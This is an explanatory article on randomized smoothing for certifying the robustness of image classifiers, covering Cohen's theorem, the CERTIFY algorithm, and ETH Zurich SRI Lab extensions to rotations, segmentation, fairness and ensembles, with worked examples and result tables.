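# Randomized smoothing at ETH Zurich's SRI Lab: probabilistic certificates of robustness

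## How randomized smoothing certifies a classifier

Randomized smoothing is a method for proving that small changes to an input cannot change a classifier's answer. It runs an ordinary classifier, usually a neural network that sorts images into classes, on many copies of one image with random noise added to each, and returns the class that gets the most votes. The winner's share of the votes is then used to compute a distance, and no change to the image smaller than that distance alters the outcome. Because the computation relies on random samples, this guarantee has a small probability of being wrong, which the user sets in advance.

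Randomized smoothing is a response to adversarial examples. Given an image that a network classifies correctly, an attacker can usually make the network misclassify it with a change too slight for a person to notice. Researchers have proposed many training methods to defend against such attacks, but Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) recount in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that most of them failed once somebody built a stronger attack. Even if an attack finds nothing, a harmful change may still exist where it did not search. A proof of robustness has to cover all the allowed changes at once, because there are too many to test individually. In *AI2*, Gehr, Mirman and colleagues (2018) give the example of a handwritten 8 in which an attacker may brighten 84 pixels, which allows more than 10^1154 different images.

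### The SRI Lab and its route to smoothing

Martin Vechev's group at ETH Zurich, the Secure, Reliable, and Intelligent Systems Lab (SRI Lab), is better known for deterministic certificates, which have no sampling error because they don't use sampling. Its verifier AI2 represents the set of altered images as one geometric shape. It then passes this shape through the network, computing at each layer a simple shape that contains every value the layer could produce. If all points of the final shape belong to the same class, the network is robust on that set. *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) introduced DeepPoly, which keeps tighter bounds on each neuron.

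The bounds are imprecise because they include values that never occur. A ReLU, the most common building block of these networks, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. When its input x may lie anywhere between −2 and 2, DeepPoly records only that the output is at least 0 and at most 0.5x + 1. At x = 0 the true output is 0, but the bounds allow anything up to 1. This imprecision builds up from layer to layer, so the verifier may fail to prove a property that holds. The largest network on which Singh and colleagues ran DeepPoly had 88,500 hidden units and worked on 28 × 28-pixel images of digits. DeepPoly took about 400 seconds per image on average. In 2019 no method of this kind had proved feasible on ImageNet, the standard collection of full-size photographs.

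Researchers outside Zurich developed randomized smoothing. Lécuyer and colleagues were the first to prove a guarantee for it as a defence, using differential privacy, a theory of how much a computation can reveal about any single record in its data. Li and colleagues then proved a stronger guarantee using information theory. Both guarantees understated how robust the smoothed classifier is. Cohen and colleagues later proved one that nobody can improve without knowing more about the classifier.

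The lab began working on randomized smoothing in 2020, when Fischer, Baader and Vechev extended it to rotations and translations in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*. *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2021) applied it to networks that label every pixel, and *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (Horváth and colleagues, 2021) applied it to ensembles. Further papers paired a robust model with an accurate one, and smoothed decision stumps (decision trees with a single split). *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024; ICML 2025) then criticised the metric used in much of this work. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, December 2025) let the amount of noise vary from one input to the next.

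### Cohen's theorem

Call the ordinary classifier the base classifier. The smoothed classifier returns, for an input x, the class that the base classifier gives most often when Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the noise level, falls independently on every pixel. Write p_A for the probability of that class under noise, its success probability, and p_B for the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that the smoothed classifier returns the same class for every input closer to x than the certified radius

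R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) ≈ 2.33. Distance is measured by the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. With pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1, a perturbation of length 1 could change one value from black to white, or shift a thousand values by 8 of the 255 brightness steps each.

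This holds for any base classifier because of how the noisy copies overlap. The noisy copies of x form a cloud around x, and an attacker who adds a perturbation δ shifts this cloud by δ. When δ is short compared with σ, the original and shifted clouds mostly overlap, so the votes cannot differ by much, whatever the base classifier does inside them.

The difference is largest for the base classifier that gives class A a share p_A of the first cloud and the smallest possible share of the second. This classifier assigns class A to the points that are most common in the first cloud relative to the second. For two Gaussian clouds of equal width, the ratio of the two densities depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of δ, so the worst base classifier has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ, with class A on the side away from the shift. This argument is a version of the Neyman–Pearson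 lemma, which identifies the best test for telling two distributions apart. Under this classifier, class A's share of the second cloud falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ), where ‖δ‖ is the length of δ. By the same reasoning, the runner-up's share can rise to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ). Class A stays ahead as long as the first quantity exceeds the second, and solving for ‖δ‖ gives R.

With two classes, σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.99, a perturbation of length 0.5 leaves class A with at least 91% of the vote, and one of length 1.0 leaves it with at least 63%. Class A is guaranteed a majority for perturbations shorter than about 1.16.

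The argument doesn't depend on layers or neurons, so the base classifier can be a network of any size or design. The theorem is tight in the sense that, for every perturbation longer than R, some base classifier with the same p_A and p_B would change its vote. But that classifier may be very different from the network in use, so R is a lower bound on the network's true robustness under smoothing and can be far below it. Cohen and colleagues construct an example in which the smoothed answer is the same for every input, yet the theorem certifies a radius arbitrarily close to zero.

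The theorem also does not guarantee that p_A is large. A network trained only on clean images tends to do badly on noisy ones, so Cohen's team, following Lécuyer's, trained the base classifier on images with the same level of noise as smoothing adds.

### The CERTIFY algorithm

For a neural network nobody can compute p_A exactly. Cohen and colleagues estimate it with an algorithm called CERTIFY:

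1. Run the base classifier on a few noisy copies of the input (n₀ = 100 in their experiments) and take the most frequent class as a guess.
2. Run it on n fresh noisy copies, usually 100,000, and count the votes for the guessed class.
3. From the count, compute a lower bound on p_A that is correct with probability at least 1 − α, where α is usually 0.001.
4. If the bound exceeds 1/2, return the class together with the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain, that is, return no class.

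Step 2 uses fresh copies so that theilk of votes that selects a class is not also used to measure its lead. Suppose two classes each have probability exactly one half. Whichever leads in a sample will look more probable than it is, and an algorithm that picked the leader and measured its lead on the same votes could issue a false certificate if either class led by enough. With fresh copies, only the class guessed in step 1 can produce a false certificate. If that guess is wrong, the class has a true probability of at most one half, so step 2 leads to abstention except with probability α.

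The bound in step 3 is the Clopper–Pearson bound, the value of p_A at which a count at least as high as the observed one would have probability exactly α. The formula in step 4 follows from the theorem by setting p_B to 1 − p_A, as if all remaining votes went to a single rival. Cohen's team found that this is usually close to what happens. When the remaining votes are scattered, though, the formula understates the radius that could be certified. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) points out that the two-class formula can certify an input even with p_A below one half. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.45 and p_B = 0.20, it gives a radius of 0.18, where CERTIFY abstains.

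Some results for σ = 0.5 and α = 0.001:

| Noisy copies (n) | Votes for the class | Lower bound on p_A | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 60,000 | 0.595 | 0.12 |
| 100,000 | 99,000 | 0.989 | 1.15 |
| 100,000 | 100,000 | 0.99993 | 1.91 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.993 | 1.23 |

With 99,000 votes out of 100,000, estimating p_A from samples reduces the radius very little, since it would be 1.16 if p_A were known to be 0.99. The reduction is much larger for a base classifier that always gives the same class, which is robust at every distance but gets a certified radius of only 1.91. After n identical votes, the best available lower bound on p_A is α^(1/n), so no input can get a radius above σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)), which is about 3.8σ for the usual settings. More samples raise this cap slowly, and a radius of 5σ would take about 24 million unanimous votes. Accepting a tenfold higher risk of error,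 α = 0.01, raises the cap only to 3.9σ.

The parameter α bounds the chance that CERTIFY certifies a radius that does not hold. CERTIFY can also miss a radius that does hold, and the chance of this error depends on the number of samples rather than being limited by α. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes the choice of sample size as a trade-off between both errors and running time. Certifying one ImageNet photograph took Cohen's team 110 seconds.

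PREDICT, a procedure for everyday use, takes less computation than certification and returns a class without a radius. It checks whether the leading class beats the runner-up by more than chance would explain, and abstains if not. With 100 noisy copies, it took 0.15 seconds per photograph and abstained on 12% of photographs. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. An attacker can exploit the abstentions, because a perturbation slightly shorter than the certified radius may leave the true vote nearly tied. PREDICT will then often abstain, although the smoothed classifier's answer has not changed.

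### Several tests on one input

The error probability α applies to a single run of CERTIFY, but many uses of smoothing need several runs to support one answer. If N tests each fail with probability α, the probability that at least one fails is at most Nα, whether or not the tests are independent. For a thousand tests at α = 0.001, this bound is 1, so it provides no guarantee. The standard remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which runs each test at α/N to keep the total error probability at most α.

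Sun and colleagues need this for their dual method. One smoothed model chooses a noise level for the image by majority vote, and a second classifies the image under that noise. The final answer is guaranteed only while both votes stay the same, so the certified radius is the smaller of the two, and each test is allowed an error probability of α/2. For a unanimous vote in the example above, halving α reduces the radius by about 0.01. Splitting α across a thousand tests would reduce it only from 1.91 to 1.82.

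The correction makes the algorithm abstain on more inputs that it could have certified, especially when samples are few or the vote is close. Segmentation requires a test for every pixel. When a single abstention invalidates the whole certificate, Fischer and colleagues judged that drawing enough samples to compensate would take too much computation. They recommend a refinement, the Holm correction, which sorts the tests by p-value, the probability of a vote at least this strong if the class should not be certified. It compares the smallest p-value with α/N, the next with α/(N − 1) and so on, and stops at the first one that exceeds its threshold. This keeps the total error below α and leaves fewer pixels unlabelled.

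### Certified accuracy and average certified radius

Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test inputs that the smoothed classifier gets right with a certified radius of at least r. At r = 0 it equals the smoothed classifier's natural accuracy, its accuracy on unperturbed inputs. Each certificate carries its own α, so among the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures in ten classes, up to ten could on average hold a false one at α = 0.001. Cohen and colleagues reported these figures for it:

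| Noise level σ | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 83% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 77% | 42% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 66% | 43% | 22% | 8% |
| 1.00 | 47% | 34% | 22% | 14% |

The zeros are partly due to the sampling cap, which is 0.95 for σ = 0.25. More noise raises the cap but lowers natural accuracy, because it obscures more of the image the base classifier has to classify.

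The dual method of Sun and colleagues aims to soften this trade-off but only partly succeeds. On CIFAR-10, with a stronger base classifier and 10,000 samples, it reached a certified accuracy of 45.3% at radius 0.5 and 6.7% at radius 2.0, compared with 39.2% and 5.3% for the best earlier method with variable noise. A fixed noise level of σ = 0.5 did better at radius 0.5, reaching 49.5% even without the fine-tuning that the dual method's classifier received, but it certified nothing at radius 2.0.

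Certified accuracy varies with the radius, so papers often summarize it with the average certified radius (ACR), the mean certified radius over the test set with misclassified inputs counted as zero. For example, if three of four images are classified correctly, with radii of 1.91, 1.15 and 0.12, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 is 50% and the ACR is 0.79. Three fifths of that ACR comes from the first image, whose noisy copies were all assigned the same class. Sun and colleagues later centred their criticism of ACR on this imbalance.

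## Certifying rotations, translations and image segmentation

Cohen's theorem covers changes that are small in pixel distance. Rotating a photograph by a few degrees changes most of its pixels, usually by a total distance far larger than the radii that smoothing can certify. But a rotation has only one parameter, its angle, so in a 2020 paper Fischer and colleagues added noise to the angle instead of the pixels. Their smoothed classifier rotates the input by many random angles, drawn from a Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and returns the class that the base classifier predicts most often.

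An attacker's rotation by γ shifts the centre of these random angles from 0 to γ, just as an added perturbation shifts the centre of the noisy copies. The theorem therefore applies with the same formula, and the certified radius is in degrees. With σ = 30° and p_A = 0.9, no rotation below about 38° can change the vote. Translations work the same way with two parameters, the horizontal and the vertical shift.

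The proof assumes that the transformation composes, meaning that applying it with γ and then with β gives exactly the same result as applying it once with β + γ. Rotations of digital images don't compose in this way, although changes in the volume of a recording do, apart from rounding, since raising the volume by 2 decibels and then by 3 is the same as raising it by 5.

### Interpolation error

A digital image has values only at the points of a grid. When software rotates it, the new grid points fall between the old ones, so the software computes each new pixel as a weighted average of the four old pixels around it (bilinear interpolation). Rotating twice means averaging twice, which gives a slightly different image from a single rotation by the total angle. If T_γ(x) is the image x after a rotation by γ, the difference is the interpolation error

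ε = T_β(T_γ(x)) − T_{β+γ}(x).

For the same reason, rotating an image by γ and then back by −γ does not restore the original. This matters when certifying an image that an attacker may already have altered. The original is generally not a rotated version of the received image, so a certificate for those versions does not cover it. A certificate against pixel perturbations does cover the original, because the original lies within the certified distance of the received image.

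BaseSPT, the simplest of the three defences that Fischer and colleagues propose, ignores interpolation error. They attacked an ordinary CIFAR-10 network by trying 100 random rotations within ±30° and keeping the worst, which lowered its accuracy from 91% to 26%. Smoothing over angles, without retraining, raised that to 85%. But the radius in the formula is no longer a guarantee. For 14 of 30 CIFAR-10 images, they found rotations inside the computed radius that changed the answer. With the image corners blacked out, the count was 10, and it fell to zero when they replaced each double rotation with a single one by the total angle, which showed that interpolation had caused those failures.

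### A smoothed classifier inside another

Fischer and colleagues use ordinary smoothing to build an inner classifier that is robust to the interpolation error. It adds Gaussian noise to the pixels and is robust to any pixel change of length up to E. If the interpolation error is never longer than E, the inner classifier gives the same class to an image rotated twice and to one rotated once by the total angle. Rotations therefore compose for this classifier, and an outer classifier can smooth over the angles as the theorem requires.

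A tight E that holds for every random angle is hard to compute. The method instead allows a small probability ρ that the error exceeds E, and treats those cases as if they all counted against the leading class:

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A − ρ) − Φ⁻¹(p_B + ρ)).

In the main experiments ρ was about 0.001, which has little effect. The nesting takes more computation, because every random rotation needs its own set of noisy copies. On CIFAR-10, 50 rotations with 15,000 copies each required 750,000 runs of the network and about 90 seconds per image. Using only 50 rotations also limits the certified radius to about 37.5° at σ = 30°, even when all 50 votes agree. The total allowed error is 1%, half of which is divided among the inner tests by a Bonferroni correction.

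The inner classifier can tolerate an E of perhaps 2 at most, so Fischer and colleagues preprocess the images to reduce the error. They black out everything outside a central circle, because a rotation moves the corners out of the frame and brings unknown content in. They also blur the image slightly, which removes much of the fine detail where interpolation errors occur. On ImageNet, the largest error they observed was 0.91 with both steps, 9.25 without the blur and 70.66 without the blackout.

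### DistSPT: estimating the error from data

DistSPT estimates E by sampling, in one of two ways. The first computes a single E from the training set and measures the share of images for which it holds. Its certificates apply to new images, including ones an attacker has already rotated, but only with the probability that E holds for the image. On MNIST, a set of small pictures of handwritten digits, this method certified 91 of 100 images after an attack with rotations within ±30°.

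The second variant computes a separate E for each test image, which gives smaller values, so the inner classifier needs less noise. But the computation requires the unrotated image, which isn't available once the classifier is in use. The certified accuracy therefore estimates how well the classifier will do on similar data, and individual answers are not certified.

The version that Fischer and colleagues published at NeurIPS 2020 contained results affected by an implementation bug, which they later fixed. The corrected figures for the first variant are:

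| Data set | E | Share of images for which E holds | Certified at 0° | at 10° | at 30° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.45 | 99% | 89% | 88% | 85% |
| CIFAR-10 (200 rotations) | 0.55 | 99% | 32% | 30% | 25% |
| Restricted ImageNet | 1.20 | 97% | 74% | 72% | 61% |
| Restricted ImageNet | 1.35 | 99% | 64% | 62% | 50% |
| ImageNet | 0.95 | 75% | 30% | 24% | 12% |
| ImageNet | 1.35 | 99% | 16% | 12% | 6% |

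Restricted ImageNet consists of photographs from ImageNet sorted into ten broad classes. The gap between 50% and 6% is due to the base classifier, which reached 78% accuracy on the restricted set and only 38% on the full one. Image size does not explain the gap, since the photographs are equally large in both sets.

The ImageNet rows also have a weaker guarantee than the others. For small images, the method bounds the error over all angles the attacker can use. It does this with interval arithmetic, which tracks a lower and an upper limit for each pixel through the calculation. This took too much computation for large photographs, so Fischer and colleagues used the largest error among ten randomly chosen attack angles. The certificates on both ImageNet sets therefore formally hold only against an attacker who picks angles at random, because one who searches for the worst angle might find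 an error above E.

### IndivSPT: reconstructing the possible originals

IndivSPT certifies each image it receives individually, without assuming that the image resembles the training data. The original image is unknown, but only certain originals could have produced the received one. The method computes limits on the value of every pixel in those possible originals, then bounds the interpolation error for all of them at once.

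Fischer and colleagues show the computation for one pixel. Suppose the attacker rotated the image by between 23° and 26°. Pixels lie at odd coordinates, two units apart, and their brightness runs from 0 to 1. Pixel (5, 1) of the received image has a brightness of about 0.9, and the task is to find what this implies about the brightness of pixel (3, 3) in the original.

1. Turn the point (5, 1) back by 23° to 26°. It lands in a small box, with a horizontal coordinate between 4.06 and 4.21 and a vertical one between 2.85 and 3.11. The value 0.9 is an average of the original pixels around some point in this box.
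2. Take the corner of the box farthest from (3, 3), where that pixel counts least. There it has a weight of about 0.37, and the other three pixels in the average share 0.63. Even if those three are completely white, they supply only 0.63 of the 0.9. Pixel (3, 3) has to supply the remaining 0.27, so its brightness is at least 0.27/0.37, or about 0.73.
3. The box also reaches into the neighbouring square of four pixels, where the same calculation gives a minimum of 0.72. Either square may be the right one, so only the weaker limit is safe. Other pixels of the received image constrain (3, 3) as well, and combining them all narrows it to between 0.73 and 1.

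After doing this for every pixel, the algorithm repeats the calculation, using the new limits instead of assuming that a neighbour could have any brightness. Ten rounds make the limits considerably tighter. The algorithm also splits the attacker's range of angles into pieces. If a piece leaves some pixel with no possible brightness, the attacker cannot have used those angles, so the algorithm discards them.

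The smoothed classifier was right for 82% of MNIST images that an attacker had rotated by up to 10°, and for 81% IndivSPT proved that the original would have received the same class. Translations by up to one pixel were harder, with 75% correct and 59% certified. The method fails on ImageNet because some pixels of the reconstructed originals remain almost unconstrained, which results in an E of around 40. A person can still easily recognise the reconstructed picture, so Fischer and colleagues see room for a better algorithm.

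### Deterministic certificates and later methods

DeepG, the SRI Lab's earlier deterministic method for the same problem, was clearly better for small images and small angles. *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* (Balunović et al., 2019) introduced DeepG, which encloses each pixel's value between two linear functions of the angle and passes these bounds through the network. It certified 62.5% of CIFAR-10 images for rotations within ±10°, while DistSPT with a separate E per image reached 37%. DeepG's certificates also apply to the network itself rather than to a smoothed version of it.

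The ranking reverses at ±30°, where DeepG certified 10.6% and DistSPT 22%, and DeepG does not scale to ImageNet. The black circle that smoothing requires complicates the comparison. When Fischer and colleagues added it to DeepG, DeepG verified only 32 of 100 CIFAR-10 images, down from 65.

*TSS* (Li, Weber and colleagues, 2020) does better than both. For rotations, it rotates the image to a fixed grid of angles, 556 of them on CIFAR-10, and runs ordinary pixel smoothing on each rotated copy instead of smoothing over angles. If every rotation between two grid angles is within the certified radius of one of these copies, the whole range is safe.

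The method bounds the distances in between by measuring them on a second, finer grid and adding a limit on how quickly they can change with the angle. The bound covers every angle, and it takes little compute because the network doesn't have to be run. Making the first grid finer brings neighbouring copies closer together, so the classifier has to tolerate smaller pixel changes. In DistSPT, by contrast, drawing more random angles does not reduce the interpolation error.

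TSS certified 70.6% of CIFAR-10 images at ±10° and 63.6% at ±30°. On ImageNet it certified 30.4% at ±30° against any attacker, rather than a random one. Its accuracy on unperturbed photographs was 46.2%, compared with 74.4% for an undefended network, and certification took 200 to 2,000 seconds per photograph. For transformations that do compose, such as brightness changes, TSS smooths over the parameter as in the original theorem. It certified 70% of ImageNet photographs against brightness changes of up to 40%.

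Like DeepG, however, TSS starts from the unaltered image. It cannot be used to determine whether an image that has already been rotated would have received the same class before the rotation, as IndivSPT was built to do. TSS came from the University of Illinois and a different group at ETH, whose members also pointed out the bug in the NeurIPS results. Vechev took over as Weber's doctoral adviser in the final months, as Weber (2023) notes in the thesis *Probabilistic Robustness Guarantees for Machine Learning Systems*.

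Some image changes, such as zoom blur and pixelation, have no convenient formula to analyse. *GSmooth* (Hao, Ying and colleagues, 2022) trains a second neural network to approximate them. This network encodes the image and the strength of the change separately and adds the two codes, so changing the strength becomes an addition inside the network. Extra noise at that point covers the part of the change that does not behave like an addition. GSmooth certified 44.6% of CIFAR-10 images against zoom blur and 45.3% against pixelation, where earlier methods certified none. On rotations within ±10° it certified 65.6%, slightly less than TSS. Its certificates depend on the quality of the bound on the difference between the approximation and the real change.

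Later methods mostly extended the range of transformations and tasks. *General Lipschitz* (2023) certifies combinations such as contrast with translation on ImageNet, and improves on TSS for most of the combinations tested. *TPC* (Chu, Li and Li, 2022) adapts transformation-specific smoothing to point clouds, the sets of three-dimensional points that laser scanners produce. *COMMIT* (2024) certifies multi-sensor object detectors when a vehicle in view turns or moves along the road. It bounds the confidence of the detection and the overlap between the predicted and true positions.

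*Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-scale Neural Networks* (2023) showed that geometric robustness could be verified on ImageNet without smoothing. Its method, GeoRobust, treats the network as a black box and searches for the worst combination of rotation, translation and scaling. The search is feasible because the attacker controls only a few parameters, however large the image is.

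### SegCertify: a certificate for every pixel

Segmentation networks assign a class to each pixel, for example road, car or pedestrian. An image from Cityscapes, a dataset of traffic scenes, has about two million pixels. The same batch of noisy copies can be used for every pixel, so the network runs no more often than for a single classification. But each pixel needs its own test, and with α = 0.001 a Bonferroni correction limits the error probability of each test to about one in two billion.

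Unstable pixels are another obstacle. Near the edge of a car, the base classifier may label a pixel as car in one noisy copy of the image and as road in another. A certificate for the whole image has only the radius of the least stable pixel, and that radius may be zero.

SegCertify, an algorithm Fischer and colleagues published in 2021, avoids this by fixing a threshold τ in advance. It returns a class for a pixel only if it can show that the success probability exceeds τ, and otherwise abstains. All classified pixels share the certified radius σΦ⁻¹(τ), which is 0.17 for σ = 0.25 and τ = 0.75.

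The threshold also makes the multiple tests easier to pass, because the algorithm only has to show that a pixel's probability exceeds τ, not find the largest possible lower bound for it. For a stable pixel, the evidence is usually very strong. If the true probability were 0.75, a hundred identical votes would occur about three times in ten trillion, which is small enough even after correcting for two million tests. Higher thresholds need more copies. At τ = 0.95, a pixel needs about 420 unanimous votes to pass the strictest test of the Holm correction, and Fischer and colleagues used 500 copies there.

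On half-size Cityscapes images, SegCertify classified 88% of pixels correctly with a certified radius of 0.17 and abstained on 6%. The same network reached 89% without smoothing, and a network trained without noise reached 96%. Certification lowers accuracy only slightly here because most abstentions fall on pixels that the network misclassifies or that are not scored in the benchmark. On Pascal Context, a harder dataset with 59 classes, the best result was 55%, with abstentions on 22% of pixels. Certifying a Cityscapes image took about 76 seconds, compared with 0.4 seconds for a single run of the network.

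The radius of 0.17 applies to the whole picture, which is very little for an image of two million pixels. Within that radius, an attacker can change one colour value by 43 of the 255 brightness steps, or all of them by less than a fiftieth of a step. Raising τ to 0.95 increases the radius to 0.41. With images at quarter size, that setting still gave 83% certified accuracy on Cityscapes, but took almost four minutes per picture.

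SegCertify also works with noise on a transformation's parameters. In an experiment on point clouds of everyday objects, Fischer and colleagues combined SegCertify with their earlier method and labelled 69% of points correctly with a guarantee against three-dimensional rotations.

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues reduced the number of abstentions in *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing* (2024). When the votes for a pixel are split between car and truck, for example, their algorithm tries to certify a broader class, such as vehicle, before abstaining. Because a broader class carries less information, they also introduced a metric that scores it lower than an exact one.

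### LASSI: similar people, similar representations

The lab also applied smoothing to fairness. In *Latent Space Smoothing for Individually Fair Representations* (2022), Peychev, Ruoss and colleagues present LASSI, which aims to guarantee that a classifier treats similar people alike. A generative model turns a photograph of a face into a list of numbers. Moving these numbers in a certain direction changes one attribute, such as skin tone, and leaves the rest of the face much the same. People who differ only by a limited step in that direction count as similar. LASSI adds noise along the direction and proves, with high probability, that the representations of all similar people lie within a certain distance of each other. A smoothed classifier that uses these representations gives all of them the same answer if its certified radius is larger than this distance. The guarantee covers only people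 whom the generative model places among the similar ones.

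## Ensembles as base classifiers, and how the gains were measured

A smoothed classifier gets a large certified radius when its base classifier gives nearly every noisy copy of an input the same class. Most earlier work pursued this by changing how a single network is trained. In *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers*, Horváth and colleagues instead trained k networks that differed only in their random seed and averaged their logits, the scores a network computes for each class before it picks the highest. The averaged logits also define a classifier, so Cohen's theorem still applies. The drawback is that every noisy copy has to pass through all k networks.

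### Why averaging raises the success probability

A network's margin is the score of the majority class minus the score of a rival class. Noise makes the margin fluctuate, and the rival gets the vote whenever the margin falls below zero.

Suppose each network's margin has variance s², and the margins of any two networks have covariance ζs². The correlation ζ is 0 if the networks fluctuate independently and 1 if they always move together. The variance of the average is the sum of k variances and k(k − 1) covariances, divided by k²:

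(ks² + k(k − 1)ζs²) / k² = s² · (1 + ζ(k − 1)) / k.

Averaging k networks leaves the mean margin unchanged and multiplies its variance by (1 + ζ(k − 1))/k. As k grows, this factor tends to ζ, because averaging cannot remove fluctuations that all the networks share.

In an invented two-class example, a single network's margin is normally distributed with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, which gives a success probability of Φ(1) = 0.84 and a radius of 1.0σ. With ten networks and ζ = 0.3, the variance is multiplied by 0.37, so the standard deviation falls to 0.61. The success probability rises to 0.95 and the radius to 1.64σ. Drawing more noisy copies would not have this effect, because it only makes the estimate of p_A more precise. For the single network, 1,000 copies would certify a radius of about 0.85σ and 100,000 about 0.985σ, but the certified radius could not exceed 1.0σ however many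 copies were drawn.

Horváth and colleagues fitted this model to 50 small networks and one CIFAR-10 image. Using fifty networks instead of one raised the expected certified radius by 191%, while drawing fifty times as many noisy samples for one network raised it by 28%. Ensembling helps most for images near a decision boundary. When p_A is already close to 1, the number of samples limits the radius more than the network does.

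The same mechanism lowers the correct class's share of the vote on an image that the average network gets wrong. If the mean margin of the correct class were −1 in the example, its share would fall from 0.16 to 0.05.

In the model, each logit is the sum of a clean part, which is the network's output on the unperturbed image, and a noise part with mean zero. The two parts are assumed to be independent, and correlations between networks are assumed to have the same pattern as those within one network, only weaker. The clean part is random because retraining with another seed would change it. The model's success probability is therefore an average over retraining as well as over noise, whereas a certificate applies to networks that are already trained. For those networks, averaging the noise parts makes the votes steadier, while averaging the clean parts only makes it less likely that the seeds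 were unlucky.

In a test with 50 networks, 100 images and 1,000 noisy copies of each image, the model closely matched the results at σ = 0.25. At σ = 1.0 the noise parts no longer had a mean near zero, because the networks are not close to linear over such distances. The model fitted again once the clean part was redefined as the average output under noise. The certificates don't depend on whether the model fits, because they are based on counted votes.

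### CertifyAdp and K-Consensus

Certifying 500 CIFAR-10 images took 4.1 hours with one 110-layer network and 41 hours with ten. Horváth and colleagues developed two techniques to reduce this time.

CertifyAdp asks only whether the certified radius is at least r, a value fixed in advance, as is usual in deterministic verification. After guessing the class as CERTIFY does, it works in stages:

1. Draw 100 fresh noisy copies and compute a lower and an upper bound on p_A.
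2. If the lower bound reaches Φ(r/σ), the success probability that radius r requires, return the class. If the upper bound is below that value, abstain.
3. If neither holds, repeat with 1,000 fresh copies, then 10,000, then 120,000. Abstain if the last stage does not certify the radius either.

For r = σ = 0.25, the required probability is 0.841. The first stage certifies an image that gets at least 96 of 100 votes and abstains if it gets 70 or fewer. Images with 71 to 95 votes need more copies.

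A Bonferroni correction gives each of the s stages an allowed error of α/s. A separate parameter β, set to 0.001, limits the chance of giving up early on an image that could have been certified. Because the test is stricter, the final stage uses 120,000 copies instead of the usual 100,000 to keep the largest certifiable radius about the same.

K-Consensus reduces how many networks have to run. It ranks them by their accuracy on noisy held-out images and runs the best K on each noisy copy of the input. If these K agree, their average decides the vote and the others don't run. The guarantee still holds because the whole procedure is itself a base classifier. With ten networks and K = 5, the ACR stayed at 0.583 and certification was 1.6 times faster. With K = 2, it was 3.25 times faster, but the ACR fell to 0.576, still above the 0.546 of a single network.

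At r = 0.25 and σ = 0.25, the two techniques together reduced the number of noisy copies by a factor of up to 55 and the time by up to 67. The time fell further because K-Consensus also skipped some networks. At r = 0.75 the factors were 5.7 and 10, because even 1,000 unanimous votes are not enough to certify that radius, so every successful certification needs the third stage.

These factors compare the ensemble under CertifyAdp with the same ensemble under CERTIFY. CertifyAdp also makes a single network 35 times faster to certify at r = 0.25. On the reported timings, the 500 images would then take about 7 minutes with one network and 37 minutes with the ensemble. The ensemble raises certified accuracy from 66.0% to 70.4%. CertifyAdp cannot produce an ACR because it doesn't measure how far beyond r the guarantee extends.

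### Results at each radius

The experiments used 500 test images from each dataset, so one percentage point is five images. The networks came from three training methods. Gaussian training, which Cohen and colleagues used, adds noise to the training images. Consistency training also penalises a network for answering differently on different noisy copies of one image. SmoothAdv trains on noisy images that an attack has made harder. These are the CIFAR-10 results for 110-layer networks at σ = 0.5, with certified accuracy in per cent:

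| Training | Networks | ACR | Certified at radius 0 | at 0.25 | at 0.5 | at 0.75 | at 1.0 | at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 1 | 0.535 | 65.8 | 54.2 | 42.2 | 32.4 | 22.0 | 10.8 |
| Gaussian | 10 | 0.648 | 69.0 | 60.4 | 49.8 | 40.0 | 29.8 | 15.0 |
| Consistency | 1 | 0.708 | 63.2 | 54.8 | 48.8 | 42.0 | 36.0 | 22.4 |
| Consistency | 10 | 0.756 | 65.0 | 59.0 | 49.4 | 44.8 | 38.6 | 26.2 |
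| SmoothAdv | 1 | 0.707 | 52.6 | 47.6 | 46.0 | 41.2 | 37.2 | 28.0 |
| SmoothAdv | 10 | 0.730 | 52.4 | 48.6 | 45.8 | 42.6 | 38.8 | 30.4 |

Gaussian training gains most from ensembling, by 3 to 8 points at every radius. Some of the other differences are only a few images. The Consistency ensemble leads by three images at r = 0.5, and the SmoothAdv ensemble trails the single network by one image at both r = 0 and r = 0.5.

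On ImageNet at σ = 1.0, an ensemble of three Consistency networks reached an ACR of 1.11, compared with 1.02 for its best member. Certified accuracy rose from 29.4% to 34.0% at radius 1.5, but only from 39.8% to 40.2% at radius 0.5, a difference of two images. An ensemble of three SmoothAdv networks did worse than its best member at small radii. Natural accuracy fell from 40.6% to 38.6%, and certified accuracy at radius 0.5 fell from 38.6% to 36.0%. The SmoothAdv networks came from earlier work that had trained them against attacks of different strengths. One had a natural accuracy of only 32.0% and lowered the average.

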